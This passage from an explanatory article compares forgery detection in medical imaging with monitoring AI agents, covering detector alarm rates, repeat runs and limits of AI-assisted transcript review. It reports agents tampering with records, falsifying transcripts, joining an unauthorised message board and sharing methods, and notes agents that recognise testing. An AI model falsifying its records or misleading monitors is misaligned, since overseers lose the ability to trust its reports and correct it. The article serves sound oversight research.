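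The Act also doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so its high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to tests of unreleased models, such as the ones in which OpenAI's agents tampered with records. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the computers that run them, but these rules don't prescribe tamper-evident logs either.

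### What carries over from medicine

Some lessons from medical imaging apply directly to AI systems, but others depend on physics or on who the forger is.

| Lesson from medical images | Does it apply to monitoring AI systems? |
|---|---|
| An unchanged file can still be false | Yes, particularly if the agent wrote it |
| Two readers of one file are one source | Yes, if two monitors read only the same transcript |
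| Removals can be harder to notice than additions | Probably, because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine |
| Noise can reveal an altered region | No, because text has no scanner noise |
| Another measurement can harm the patient | Mostly not, because developers can repeat many tasks safely |
| A new scan or a biopsy can show what is really there | Partly, because hidden tests can check a program but not an intention |
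| Forgery is probably rare | Not a safe assumption if training rewards it |

At the falsification rate in the last row, a much larger share of a detector's alarms would be real. In the hospital example, only about one in 418 of the 96% detector's alarms was real. If 7% of transcripts contained falsified parts, as in METR's investigation, about 64% of its alarms would be. The 7% figure comes from agents that had joined the unauthorised message board, so it would be a mistake to expect the same rate among agents in general. But a company investigating a similar group could reasonably check every alarm.

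Rare events are also less independent among AI agents than among patients. One forged scan gives little reason to suspect the next patient's scan, but if one copy of a model learns to falsify its transcripts, thousands of other copies may falsify theirs too. In July, agents also shared methods with one another. An overseer who finds one case should therefore check other runs of the same model, including those that triggered no alarm.

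Developers' biggest practical advantage over doctors is that they can repeat a task without exposing anyone to radiation. They can restart an agent from the same point on a clean machine, with a test that the agent has never seen. The repeat is a useful second source only if the agent can't reach both records. Its result may also differ for innocent reasons, since agents often behave differently from one run to the next, or because the agent recognises that it is being tested.

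The amount of evidence is a bigger problem here than in radiology. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the July incident and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. If text in a transcript misleads these AI overseers, a human reviewer who reads only their summary is in the same position as the treating doctor who never opens the scan. The reviewer can at least read a random sample of the original transcripts, from a copy that the monitored agents couldn't access.
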